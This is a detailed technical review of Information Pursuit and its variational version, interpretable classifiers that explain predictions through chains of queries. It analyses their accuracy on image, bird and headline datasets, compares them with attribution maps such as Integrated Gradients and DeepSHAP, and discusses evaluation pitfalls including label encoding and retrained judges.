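Each of the three image sets has ten classes, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 28 by 28 pixels. MNIST contains handwritten digits, KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing and shoes. The originals are greyscale, and the researchers turned every pixel black or white. The cut-off was half of full brightness for the digits and characters and a tenth for the clothing, according to the 2023 V-IP paper by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which reused the procedure.

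Each query reveals one 3 by 3 patch. For a picture of trousers, the first patch, at the top centre, was all white, which ruled out shoes. The second, at the lower left, was black, so the object was too narrow for a shirt or a coat. The third showed the gap between the legs, and the probability of "trouser" jumped to nearly 100 percent.

The bird task (CUB in the tables below) uses the 312 attributes as queries. New photographs come without annotations, so a network has to supply the answers.

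The news task starts from 200,853 articles that the Huffington Post published between 2012 and 2018 under 41 category labels. The researchers merged duplicates such as "Arts & Culture" and "Culture & Arts", dropped vague labels such as "Impact", and kept the ten most frequent categories, which left 132,508 articles. The input is the headline joined to a one- or two-sentence description. Each query checks whether one of 1,000 word stems occurs in this text ("citi" covers both "city" and "cities"). The average text contains only 8.6 of these stems, so nearly every answer is "no".

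### What each baseline isolates

The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each model labelled correctly.

| Dataset | Decision tree | Information Pursuit | Same generative model, all answers | Black box, all answers | Black box, unrestricted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.23 | 96.78 | 99.05 | 99.15 | 99.83 |
| KMNIST | 78.00 | 91.02 | 94.25 | 95.10 | 98.83 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 80.80 | 85.60 | 87.56 | 88.43 | 96.70 |
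| CUB | 68.80 | 76.73 | 76.80 | 76.30 | 82.70 |
| HuffPost | 63.00 | 71.21 | 71.72 | 71.48 | 86.45 |

The decision tree is also explainable by design and uses the same queries, but it chooses them by counting training examples. IP is 4.8 to 13 percentage points more accurate, which is good evidence that a generative model makes better use of a query set than counting. The researchers did not report how many queries the tree used, so the table does not show which model gives shorter explanations.

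The generative model with all answers is IP without a stopping rule, so it receives the answer to every query. The difference in accuracy between it and IP is the accuracy lost by keeping the chain short. The black box on the same answers is an ordinary network trained to predict the label from them, so comparing it with the generative model shows whether the generative model fails to use some of the information in the answers. The unrestricted black box receives the original image or text, and how much more accurate it is than the black box on the answers shows roughly how much information the query set leaves out.

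Subtracting neighbouring columns, from Information Pursuit rightwards, splits the total loss, in percentage points, into these parts:

| Source of the loss | MNIST | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CUB | HuffPost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using only the answers | 0.68 | 3.73 | 8.27 | 6.40 | 14.97 |
| Using the generative model | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.87 | −0.50 | −0.24 |
| Stopping early | 2.27 | 3.23 | 1.96 | 0.07 | 0.51 |
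| Total | 3.05 | 7.81 | 11.10 | 5.97 | 15.24 |

The generative model loses less than one point of accuracy on every dataset, which supports the researchers' claim that it is competitive with a black box given the same answers. The negative figures on CUB and HuffPost are probably noise. CUB's test set has 5,794 bird photographs, so sampling error alone is about half a point there.

### The cost of stopping early

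Stopping early barely reduces accuracy on birds and headlines, where IP used the information rule and continued until no remaining query would add much information. It reduces accuracy more on digits and clothing. On MNIST, it raises the error rate from 0.95 to 3.22 percent and accounts for most of the accuracy loss. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set each stopping point at the bend in a curve of test accuracy against chain length, so a user who wanted fewer errors could choose a later one.

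The image results also show that the probabilities accompanying each chain can be too high. IP stopped on these tasks at 99 percent confidence. If that figure were right, about one label in a hundred would be wrong, but about one in seven was wrong on Fashion-MNIST and one in eleven on KMNIST. Images that never reached the threshold cannot explain this. The average chain on Fashion-MNIST had 14.5 queries, so no more than 1.4 percent of the images could have used all 676. A plausible cause is the model's assumption that pixels are independent given the label and the hidden variable, which would make it count related pixels as separate evidence.

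### The cost of the query set

Together, the 676 patches cover every pixel, so a classifier that receives all the answers has the complete black-and-white image and lacks only the shades of grey. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST to the missing greys, since a shirt and a pullover can have the same outline. But their classifier is also a small network with four convolutional layers, compared against the best published result for each dataset, so part of the 8.27-point loss may come from the weaker network. Training the same network on grey and on black-and-white images would separate the two effects.

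The same difficulty arises with the headlines. The unrestricted black box is BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, which reached 86.45 percent accuracy after the researchers fine-tuned it. The black box that uses only the word answers is a small network trained from scratch, and it reached 71.48 percent. The researchers attribute the gap to word order, which the queries ignore. BERT's pretraining and its access to words outside the list of 1,000 may also account for some of it. In one of the researchers' examples, IP chose "Queer Voices" with little confidence, and they suggest the reason was that the vocabulary lacked informative words such as "drag". A longer word list might have helped there, even without information about word order.

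Both black-box figures for birds come from earlier work on concept bottleneck models. The 82.70 percent matches a network without a bottleneck in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020). In the same paper, a network that learned the attributes as a side task reached 83.8 percent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say they took the 76.30 percent from the version that learns the attributes first and then the species. But Koh and colleagues report an error of 24.3 percent for that version, or 75.7 percent accuracy, and they used 112 attributes instead of 312.

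The last stage in Koh and colleagues' bird models is linear, so each species score is a weighted sum of the attribute scores. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reject linearity as often unrealistic, but on birds their more flexible model, IP, was only about a percentage point more accurate than the linear one. Its clearer advantage was needing 14.7 answers on average instead of 112. Koh and colleagues also trained both stages together, keeping the last stage linear, and reached 80.1 percent accuracy, higher than IP. Joint training lets the attribute scores change to improve species prediction, which can make them less accurate measures of the attributes they are named after.

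### Chain length and patch size

IP needed on average 5.2 queries for MNIST, 12.9 for KMNIST, 14.5 for Fashion-MNIST, 14.7 for birds and 199.3 for headlines. These averages are about 2 percent or less of the query set for the first three datasets, 5 percent for birds and 20 percent for headlines.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues take the order of the three image sets as a sign that harder tasks need longer explanations. But part of the difference comes from the stopping rule, which required five confident steps in a row only for KMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Without the four extra steps, the averages for these two sets would be at most 8.9 and 10.5. Both are still above the third set's 5.2, so the order probably holds, but with a smaller gap.

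The word chains are also hard to read because they can be long. One text about visiting New York took 125 queries. The first "yes" was for "eat", which moved the probability to "Food & Drink" and "Wellness". After further matches for "citi", "visit", "york" and "bar", the prediction became "Travel". The researchers show only the 20 queries that changed the probabilities most, which makes the figure readable. But the prediction also depended on the other 105 answers, since many absent words can matter together even if each one shifts the probabilities only slightly. The displayed list is therefore a summary and lacks the guarantee of completeness that distinguishes a by-design explanation.

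On MNIST, Chattopadhyay and colleagues also varied the size of the patch:

| Patch size | Queries | Pixels revealed | Share of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 2.7% |
| 2 × 2 | 9.6 | 32.8 | 4.2% |
| 3 × 3 | 5.2 | 44.7 | 5.7% |
| 4 × 4 | 4.6 | 54.7 | 6.9% |

Going from 3 by 3 to 4 by 4 saves only 0.6 queries and adds ten pixels. The larger patches also overlap more, and about a quarter of their pixels had already appeared in an earlier patch. The researchers chose 3 by 3 because such a patch usually shows a single edge or stroke, whereas single pixels mean little and a larger patch mixes several features. They did not test this judgement by asking people to read the chains. They also give no accuracy for the other sizes. Accuracy may differ between sizes even though all four chains ended at 99 percent confidence, because that confidence was unreliable.

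### What a bird attribute means after cleaning

Accuracy on birds depends on replacing the original annotations, for which one paid online worker judged each photograph, with the majority vote within each species. Chattopadhyay and colleagues adopted this step from Koh and colleagues. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes it as standard practice that raises performance, but warns that it can harm fairness.

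The vote changes an attribute's meaning from what a person saw in one photograph to what is typical of the species. The two differ when a part is hidden or when the bird is of the sex whose plumage is photographed less often.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the two meanings differ by comparing the majority-vote labels with the original annotations on the 112 attributes that concept models usually use. The two agreed for only about 82 percent of image-attribute pairs. Agreement rose to only 84 percent when the comparison was limited to annotations made with the highest certainty, so hesitant annotators are not the main reason for the mismatch. Koh and colleagues' networks matched the majority-vote labels about 97 percent of the time. A network that reported only what was visible in each photograph could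 not score so high, so these networks must also fill in what is typical of the species.

Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers to name the species from the original human annotations alone. The best one reached 37.5 percent accuracy, about half of what IP achieved from a network's answers. Noise explains part of this gap, since a single annotator makes mistakes and a yes-or-no label cannot show that a colour is faint. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat the figure as a rough reference rather than an upper limit.

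Another of their experiments does not rely on the annotations in the same way. They limited the attribute network to small local patches of the photograph, so that it could no longer use the whole bird to judge one part. The accuracy of species predictions from its attribute scores fell from 72 to 43 percent. Even then, the network often used the head to judge attributes of the body, wings and tail. They also tested concept embedding models, a variant of the concept bottleneck that stores each concept as a list of numbers. Covering the relevant part of the bird barely changed these models' scores.

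None of these experiments tested IP, but its answers come from a network trained on majority-vote labels in the same way, with 312 attributes instead of 112. The experiments therefore give strong reason to doubt that its "yes" to the belly question is based on the belly. Using the query set appears to lower accuracy on birds by 6.40 points, but this figure probably underestimates the loss, because the answers may carry hidden information about the species. If each answer depended only on the part it names, accuracy might be far lower.

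### V-IP against reinforcement learning and random questions

V-IP's speed made larger experiments practical. V-IP would take about two hours to classify the MNIST test set one image at a time, compared with four weeks for the original IP. In 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared V-IP with the original method, with random queries and with RAM and RAM+, two reinforcement learning methods that learn by trial and error from rewards. RAM receives a reward only after the last query, and RAM+ after every query. They scored each method by the area under the curve of test accuracy against chain length, so a method scores well if it becomes accurate after few queries.

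| Dataset | Random | RAM | RAM+ | IP | V-IP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.868 | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.964 | 0.956 |
| KMNIST | 0.775 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.872 | 0.911 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.735 | 0.770 | 0.804 | 0.831 | 0.849 |
| CUB | 0.557 | 0.662 | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.716 |
| HuffPost | 0.423 | 0.389 | 0.431 | 0.691 | 0.680 |

V-IP was more accurate than both reinforcement-learning methods on every dataset. It was more accurate than the original IP on two datasets and less accurate on three. The researchers ran the other methods five times each but ran IP only once because it requires so much computation, so the narrow differences are uncertain. The paper's appendix lists V-IP's score on headlines as 0.664 instead of 0.680, but IP leads either way.

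The headline results partly reflect how each classifier was trained, not only how well each method chooses questions. RAM scored below random selection, but random selection used V-IP's classifier, which had trained on random sets of answers, while RAM trained its classifier as it learned which questions to choose. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspect that this joint training hurt RAM when it had 1,000 queries to choose from.

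At its stopping point, V-IP was slightly more accurate than IP on the three image sets but needed more queries (20.3 instead of 12.9 on KMNIST, for example). On birds it was less accurate and also needed more queries, reaching 75.2 percent after 18.8. On headlines it reached only 67.2 percent after an average of 195.9 queries, although it used the 99 percent confidence rule there. Given that average, V-IP can have used all 1,000 words without reaching 99 percent confidence on fewer than a fifth of the headlines. Even if it mislabelled all of those, no more than 84 percent of its confident labels were correct. V-IP was therefore overconfident, as the generative version was.

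Although IP outperformed reinforcement learning, more recent evidence is less favourable to greedy selection. *AFABench* (2025), a common benchmark for methods that choose which features to observe, groups IP's rule with the "myopic" methods, which look only one step ahead. *BRiG-AFA* (2026) compares a myopic method with one that also estimates the value of later choices. On a version of Fashion-MNIST with 20 available pixels, planning ahead gave 49.78 percent accuracy after four pixels, against 39.58 percent for the myopic method. The advantage fell to about two points after eight pixels and nearly vanished after sixteen. Averaged over five chain lengths, the myopic method was hardly better than random choice (52.57 against 52.40 percent). Twenty single pixels are a much poorer query set than 676 patches, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Still, the result shows that a greedy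 rule can choose poorly on real images when the chain has to be short, which is when a good choice matters most for an explanation.

### Colour photographs

The 2023 study also included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs with ten and a hundred classes. Each of the 49 queries reveals an 8 by 8 patch. In one example, "cat" became the most probable label after the first patch showed a snout, but the prediction settled on "dog" after a later patch showed the left ear. V-IP reached 93.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 9.8 queries on average, and 75.2 percent on CIFAR-100 after 12.8. Ordinary networks given the whole image reached 95.5 and 79.8 percent.

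Here the query set does not reduce accuracy, because the patches keep their colours and together contain the entire photograph. But the explanations are much less selective than on MNIST. Ten patches of this size can cover about 60 percent of the image, and thirteen can cover 80 percent, though overlaps reduce both figures. A deep network then classifies the revealed patches. The chain shows which patches the network received, but a reader still has to guess what it recognised in them, much as with an attribution map.

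V-IP also beat earlier patch-selection methods on both datasets at the same number of queries. The curves for those methods came from an earlier paper, so differences between the underlying networks may have contributed to the gap.

The 2023 paper cites the criticisms of post-hoc explanations as a reason to build by-design models, but it does not test V-IP against any post-hoc method. It compares V-IP only with other ways of choosing queries and with the accuracy of black boxes. These comparisons show that V-IP makes question-based classification much faster at a similar accuracy, but they do not show whether its query chains explain a prediction better than an attribution map would.

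## Question chains against Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP on small images

Only one experiment in the 2022 study compares question chains with attribution maps. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suspected that attribution maps are unreliable because they aren't designed to find evidence sufficient for the model's prediction. To illustrate this, they took the same number of image patches from Information Pursuit (IP), Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP and measured how well each set identified the label.

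### The procedure and the scores

For each test image, the researchers ran IP until it stopped and counted its queries, $L$. For each attribution method, they then computed a map for the label that a black box predicted, averaged the scores within every 3 by 3 patch, and took the patch with the highest average. They set the scores of its nine pixels to zero before choosing the next patch, and repeated this until they had $L$ patches. Zeroing makes repeats less likely but still allows overlap. A patch one pixel to the right of a selected one has only three new pixels, but it is still chosen next if their scores are high enough.

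A variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on pixels and labels then estimated the label from the selected patches alone. The researchers measured each explanation method by the percentage of images for which the VAE's most probable label was the true one. They ran each attribution method twice, once with signed scores and once with absolute scores. Signed scores rank evidence for the predicted label highest and evidence against it lowest. Absolute scores ignore the sign, so strong evidence against the label ranks as high as strong evidence for it.

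| Patches selected by | MNIST | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Pursuit | 96.78 | 91.02 | 85.60 |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 78.48 | 84.87 | 78.49 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 70.39 | 84.72 | 64.95 |
| DeepSHAP, signed | 87.98 | 88.90 | 88.36 |
| DeepSHAP, absolute | 84.80 | 84.56 | 84.35 |
| *Average number of patches* | 5.2 | 12.9 | 14.5 |

IP beat the best attribution method by 8.80 percentage points on the digits and by 2.12 on the Japanese characters. On the clothing pictures, DeepSHAP beat IP by 2.76 points. With 10,000 images in each test set, the sampling error of any one score is under half a point, so these three gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

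The researchers claim more than the test supports. In their list of contributions, they describe IP's explanations as "shorter and more predictive of the class label" than post-hoc ones. The test cannot show that they are shorter, because every method's explanations were the same length as IP's. The researchers also present the result as evidence that IP is more faithful to the underlying model, but the score is based on true labels and doesn't measure what a model used to make its prediction. The test supports only the claim that IP's explanations are more predictive, and only on two of the three image sets.

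The comparison also leaves out the bird and news tasks, although the abstract mentions both vision and language tasks before claiming superiority over post-hoc explanations. There was no obvious technical obstacle, since the researchers had already trained a small network on the answers for the 1,000 words, and an attribution method can score those as easily as pixels. Headlines would have been a hard test for IP because it uses most of its roughly 200 queries per text on absent words, whereas a method with access to the whole text could start with the nine or so listed words that are present and have about 190 queries left.

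### Which network the maps explained

The maps explain the predictions of a black box that Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe only as a model trained on the answers to all the queries. The journal version is no more specific. The closest match is the four-layer convolutional network they trained on the black-and-white images for their accuracy comparison.

A sufficient explanation should lead the judge to the label that the network predicted, even when the network was wrong. If the network classifies a shirt as a coat, faithful patches should lead the judge to the label "coat", which counts as a failure under the 2022 score. The study does not report how often the judge and the network agreed, but their separate accuracies limit the possible range. The share of images on which two classifiers disagree is at least the difference between their accuracies and at most the sum of their error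 rates. If the four-layer network was the one explained, the limits for DeepSHAP with signed scores are as follows.

| | MNIST | KMNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the network | 99.15% | 95.10% | 88.43% |
| Accuracy of the judge on DeepSHAP's patches | 87.98% | 88.90% | 88.36% |
| Possible agreement between the two | 87.1–88.8% | 84.0–93.8% | 76.8–99.9% |

The missing figure hardly matters for the digits. Given DeepSHAP's patches, the judge did not choose the network's label for at least 11 percent of the images, so the patches were insufficient for this judge in those cases. For the clothing images, without the missing figure, the share of predictions that the patches failed to reproduce could be anywhere from near zero to almost a quarter.

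Scoring agreement under the same judge would not have settled the comparison either. By definition, IP predicts the most probable label given its question chain, so a judge that uses the same probabilities always gives the same label.

### The judge and the budget favour Information Pursuit

The judge is very probably the same model that IP uses to choose patches. The researchers describe both as a VAE that learns the joint distribution of pixels and labels, and IP's scores in this test match its ordinary accuracy to two decimal places. If so, IP picked each patch because it was informative under the judge's probabilities. DeepSHAP picked patches that mattered to a different network, which may combine pixels in ways the VAE does not.

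An experiment in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how much higher a method can score when its own predictor evaluates its explanations. The paper's post-hoc method, REAL-X, trains one network to select pixels and another to predict the label from whatever pixels it receives. On MNIST, the predicting network reached 93.8 percent accuracy with the selected pixels, while a separate network trained with the same objective reached only 86.7 percent with the same pixels. Part of the higher accuracy apparently came from a selection that suited the peculiarities of REAL-X's own predictor.

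That drop of 7.1 points is nearly as large as IP's lead over DeepSHAP on the digits, and more than three times its lead on the characters. IP might lose less than REAL-X under a new judge, because REAL-X trains its selecting network to raise the predictor's score and lets it use the whole image, which gives it more opportunity to exploit the predictor's quirks. But the 2022 study used only one judge, so it didn't test this.

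The budget helps IP in a less obvious way, because IP stops when its own evidence has made the model 99 percent confident, while the attribution methods must stop at the same count whatever their patches contain. In a toy example, images have 100 pixels and belong to two equally common classes, A and B. Each pixel is white with probability 0.55 in class A and 0.45 in class B, independently of the others. One procedure reveals pixels at random until one colour leads by three, then picks the class that colour favours. It needs 8.8 pixels on average and is right 65 percent of the time. A second procedure reveals as many pixels in each image as the first did, also at random, and is right only 61 percent of the time. Since both choose pixels at random, the whole difference comes from the first procedure stopping when its evidence happens to be lopsided.

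The same number of patches may also reveal different numbers of pixels. On the digits, IP's 5.2 patches covered 44.7 pixels out of a possible 46.8, so they hardly overlapped. Overlap is of little use to IP because pixels already revealed add no information. High attribution scores often lie close together, for example along one stroke, so the patches covering them may overlap more. The study does not report how many pixels the attribution methods revealed.

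### Evidence from black patches

IP often gets useful evidence from blank patches. For one handwritten 0, the first patch was at the centre of the image and entirely black, which concentrated the probability on 0 and 7. The second patch had a white corner at the lower left, where a 7 would be black, and the chain ended with the correct label after a third patch. For a handwritten 5, the first two answers were the same as for the 0, but the third patch, on the left side, was black, which lowered the probability of 0.

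Integrated Gradients may have been unable to show such evidence, because it gives zero to any pixel that matches its baseline, which is usually black. The researchers don't state their baseline in the description of the experiment. If it was black, every all-black patch had an average score of exactly zero, and the procedure would have selected one only after using up every patch with a positive average. The empty centre of the 0 would then practically never appear in the explanation.

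DeepSHAP compares the image with a set of background examples instead. Many digits have a stroke through the centre, so a black centre differs from the background and can receive a high score. This may be one reason DeepSHAP's signed scores beat those of Integrated Gradients on all three sets, by 4.0 to 9.9 points. If so, part of the poor result for Integrated Gradients comes from its baseline, which a user can change. A grey baseline, or an average over several baselines, might do better.

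### Selecting patches with the prediction already known

One feature of the test favours the attribution methods. IP must choose each patch from the answers it already has, without access to the rest of the image. An attribution method starts from the whole image and the network's prediction, so it can choose patches that support that prediction.

The 100-pixel images show how much this can matter. Each white pixel multiplies the odds of class A by 0.55/0.45, and each black pixel divides them by the same amount. An ideal judge with all 100 pixels names the correct class 84 percent of the time, and with ten random pixels it does so 62 percent of the time. Suppose now that a network has predicted class A and a method selects ten pixels that support this, which means ten white ones. Images of class B have 45 white pixels on average, so ten are always easy to find. If the judge treats the ten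 pixels as an ordinary sample, it calculates

$$\frac{P(A\mid\text{ten white pixels})}{P(B\mid\text{ten white pixels})}=\left(\frac{0.55}{0.45}\right)^{10}\approx 7.4,$$

which is a probability of 88 percent for class A. It arrives at this figure whether the network was right or wrong.

| Pixels given to the judge | Judge is correct | Judge's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 84% | 84% |
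| Ten at random | 62% | 62% |
| Ten that support the prediction of an ideal network | 84% | 88% |
| Ten that support the true class | 100% | 88% |

In the third row, ten pixels score as well as the whole image, but only because the judge's answer now matches the network's. The explanation is most misleading when an image has nearly equal numbers of white and black pixels. If 51 are white and 49 are black, all 100 pixels together give class A a probability of only 60 percent, while the ten selected pixels give it 88 percent. A procedure that revealed pixels at random until the judge reached 88 percent would need about 76 on average, if the supply of pixels were unlimited.

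The same example suggests why signed scores did better than absolute ones. With a background that is half white and half black, every pixel has an attribution of the same size, positive if it supports the prediction and negative if it doesn't. Ranking by signed score selects ten supporting pixels. Ranking by absolute score leaves all 100 pixels tied, so the selection is arbitrary and the judge's accuracy falls from 84 to 62 percent. With Integrated Gradients and a black baseline, only white pixels have nonzero scores, so ranking by absolute score always selects white pixels. The judge then always answers A and is right half the time.

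In the 2022 results, signed scores beat absolute ones in all six pairs. The difference was largest for Integrated Gradients on clothing (13.5 points) and smallest for the same method on the Japanese characters (0.15 points, effectively a tie). This pattern is consistent with signed scores gaining by hiding evidence against the predicted label, but it doesn't prove that cause, since absolute values may also promote noisy patches.

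DeepSHAP's win on clothing may have the same cause. The judge was 88.36 percent accurate with DeepSHAP's patches, 14.5 of them on average, while the same kind of model was only 87.56 percent accurate with all 676 patches. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had expected the figure for all patches to be an upper bound on IP's accuracy. More evidence cannot make an ideal judge less accurate, so the extra 80 correct images need another explanation. A possible one is that the four-layer network was better than the judge at recognising clothing, with an accuracy of 88.43 percent. If the maps explained that network, patches chosen to support its predictions would pass some of its advantage on to the judge. This is an inference from the published scores, and the study did not test it.

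There are reasons for caution. On the digits and the Japanese characters, the judge's accuracy with DeepSHAP's patches was 11.2 and 6.2 points below the network's, so patches chosen for a prediction do not always convey it. The two clothing figures are also not strictly comparable, because the researchers sampled the VAE's hidden variable from its encoder when all the patches were available, but used Langevin sampling for IP's partial evidence. They expected the encoder to give better results, which makes the excess harder to dismiss. Finally, the VAE probably counts related pixels as separate evidence, and leaving out most of the image might correct that error without conveying any prediction.

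The images that the network mislabels could help decide between these explanations. If the judge repeats the network's particular mistakes when given DeepSHAP's patches, the choice of patches is conveying the network's prediction. If the judge often names the correct garment instead, the patches are helping in some other way.

### Explanations that encode the label

Before the 2022 study appeared, Jethani and colleagues had described a more extreme version of this problem in L2X, a 2018 method that trains a selecting network and a predicting network together. When they limited it to one pixel per handwritten digit, it reached 96.0 percent accuracy, even though the brightness of one pixel cannot distinguish ten digits. The selecting network had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, which the predicting network had learned to decode. The researchers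 also proved that one feature is always enough for this encoding if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as labels.

To detect such codes, they built an evaluation model called EVAL-X. It is trained to predict the label from random subsets of pixels, which include each pixel with 50 percent probability, and never on any method's selections. When given only the single pixel L2X selected from each image, EVAL-X was 11.4 percent accurate, barely better than guessing.

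Like EVAL-X, the judge in the 2022 study could not learn to infer the class from the positions of the selected patches, because it learned from complete images and the researchers did not retrain it on those patches. It also treats the pixels outside the patches as unknown, whereas many other tests paint them black and so produce images unlike any the model met in training. These merits do not protect the experiment against one-sided selection, because ten white pixels mislead the judge through their values, as they would an EVAL-X judge.

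Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) analysed this second problem in *Don't be fooled*. They call a method class-dependent if it computes a different map for each label. Integrated Gradients and the SHAP family, which includes DeepSHAP, both do this. They proved that a map for the true label can select features that predict that label better than the full input does, as happens in the last row of the table above. A map for the predicted label cannot predict better than the full input on average if the judge knows the true probabilities, but for some inputs it can still make the predicted label look more likely than it is. In one of their examples, a hospital patient has a 55 percent chance of readmission. If an explanation leaves out the word "denies" from a note that the patient "denies chest pain", the chance may appear to be 80 percent.

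The 2022 study computed its maps for the predicted label, so DeepSHAP's patches could not have beaten the complete image under an ideal judge. They did beat it on clothing images, which suggests flaws in the judge as well as something in the patches.

As a remedy, Jethani and colleagues recommend methods that keep the label probabilities given the selected features close to those given the whole input, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The optimisation problem that IP approximates has the same constraint. These methods would be a closer comparison for IP than Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, because they are post-hoc methods with the same goal as IP. One of them, REAL-X, was available a year before the 2022 study.

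A general definition of the problem came later. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define encoding through conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing which features the method selected helps to predict the label even after one knows their values. Writing $x_S$ for the values of the selected features, encoding means that

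$$P(Y\mid x_S,\ \text{the method selected } S)\neq P(Y\mid x_S).$$

In the example, a reader who treats the ten white pixels as an ordinary sample would give class A a probability of 88 percent. A reader who knew how the method had selected them would infer only that an ideal network had predicted A, and would lower the probability to 84 percent. The same researchers found that explanations generated by a large language model can also encode.

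There is a strong case that IP passes this test on patches and words. Each query depends only on the earlier answers, which are all in the chain, so the choice of queries adds no information beyond the answers. The exception is when the reported chain leaves out the queries IP uses during the waiting period before it stops. This reasoning is a better argument for question chains than the accuracy table, because it follows from the method and doesn't depend on a judge. It does not apply to the bird attributes, whose answers can carry hidden information about the species.

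An IP chain can branch on a variable only after querying it, so its explanation also includes every answer that influenced the later questions. Jethani and colleagues (2021) generated data in which the sign of one variable controls which of the others determine the label. Methods that train a selector and predictor together can omit this controlling variable, because their choice of the other features already reveals its sign. L2X included it in only 24 to 62 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, while REAL-X always included it.

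### Disagreement over retrained judges

Instead of using a fixed judge, an experimenter can train a new one for each explanation method. In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, the experimenter deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered images and records how much accuracy drops. Retraining ensures that the network is tested on the kind of images it was trained on. But as Jethani and colleagues point out, it also lets the network learn any code contained in the selection of pixels.

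Later work found further problems with ROAR. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) proves that attributions with less information about the model can receive better ROAR scores. It also reports that simple processing that ignores the model often improves the score, because ROAR is biased towards blurry maps. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) disputes ROAR's best-known result, that many popular attribution methods do no better than random. It attributes this result mainly to an unrealistic assumption in the test, and identifies a "Sign" issue as a concrete violation of that assumption. It also finds limitations in some of the attribution methods.

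This dispute affects part of Chattopadhyay and colleagues' case against post-hoc explanations, because one of the studies they cite, *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021), uses a test that builds on ROAR. For plain gradients, that test also ranks pixels by the gradient's absolute value. The fixed judge in the 2022 experiment avoids the problems of retraining, but its main weakness is that it comes from one of the methods being compared.

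### Controls for a fair rerun

The simplest missing controls are $L$ patches chosen at random for each image and a selection of patches near the centre. Without them, Integrated Gradients' score of 78.48 percent on the digits is hard to interpret, since digits are centred and a few patches almost anywhere on the strokes may reveal a lot. Random questions did fairly well on the digits in the 2023 V-IP comparison, so random patches can be a strong baseline. A random baseline with IP's budget would also show how much the stopping rule contributes.

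The rerun also needs an evaluation network that was not used to choose the patches, so it must be separate from both IP's model and the network that the maps explain. It could be trained on random subsets of pixels, as in EVAL-X, but these should include very small subsets. EVAL-X reveals half of the pixels on average, whereas IP reveals about 6 percent of a digit, and a network may perform poorly on amounts of evidence that were rare in its training. Two evaluation networks with different architectures would be better than one, because a lead that holds under both is unlikely to depend on the quirks of either.

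Running Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP on the VAE classifier that IP uses would make all three methods explain the same model. The experimenter could then report label accuracy and agreement with that model separately, and check the images that the model gets wrong. Comparing the judge's probabilities for the selected patches with those for the whole image would reveal one-sided selection, which can score well on accuracy alone.

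Finally, the comparison should use several budgets that are not set by IP's stopping rule. *Don't be fooled* does this with an inclusion curve, which plots the judge's performance as the share of revealed features rises from 0 to 100 percent, and averages over the whole curve. For overlapping patches, the budget should count distinct pixels. At 100 percent, every method has revealed the complete image, so all the scores must be equal. With the 2022 judge on clothing, DeepSHAP's score would therefore have to fall from 88.36 percent to about 87.56 percent by the end of the curve, and IP's would have to rise by about two points. The published test reports only one point on each curve, at the length where IP stopped.

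## Natural images with questions written by a language model

The bird classifier in the 2022 study could use questions about belly colour because annotators had recorded 312 attributes for the photographs. Nobody has recorded such attributes for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. From 2023, researchers who had worked on V-IP, the version of Information Pursuit in which a trained network selects each question, replaced the annotators with pretrained models. A language model wrote the questions, and a vision-language model answered them.

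The answers came from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on pairs of pictures and captions. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and a picture and its own caption end up with similar embeddings. To score the concept $c$, say "yellow belly", in a photograph $x$, one takes the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

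$$s_c(x)=\frac{I(x)\cdot T(c)}{\|I(x)\|\,\|T(c)\|}.$$

The method needs no manual labeling, so it works for any concept that can be written as a phrase. But it produces a continuous score, and there is no obvious way to convert that score into "yes" or "no".

### Questions from GPT-3, scores from CLIP

Chan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions*, asked GPT-3 to list useful visual attributes for each class and turned every entry into a query (for example, "Size: medium" became "medium size"). This gave 204 queries for CIFAR-10, 518 for the CUB birds, 1,152 for CIFAR-100, 2,491 for Places365 (photographs of 365 kinds of scene) and 4,495 for ImageNet. V-IP then used CLIP's scores as the answers to these queries.

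V-IP reached 94.11 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 30 queries, 67.11 percent on ImageNet after 45, and 63.55 percent on the bird dataset. The baseline was an ordinary network that received the scores for all the queries. V-IP matched its accuracy after about 100 queries on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet and Places365, but never on the bird dataset or CIFAR-100. Because the baseline also depends on the query list, comparing V-IP with it can't measure how much information the list leaves out.

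On the bird dataset, Chan and colleagues also compared GPT-3's queries with the 312 human-made attributes, using CLIP scores for both. Accuracy was similar for roughly the first 16 queries, but after 96 it was about 7 points higher with GPT-3's list. That list is two-thirds longer, which gave V-IP more queries to choose from, so the higher accuracy may not mean that GPT-3's queries are better.

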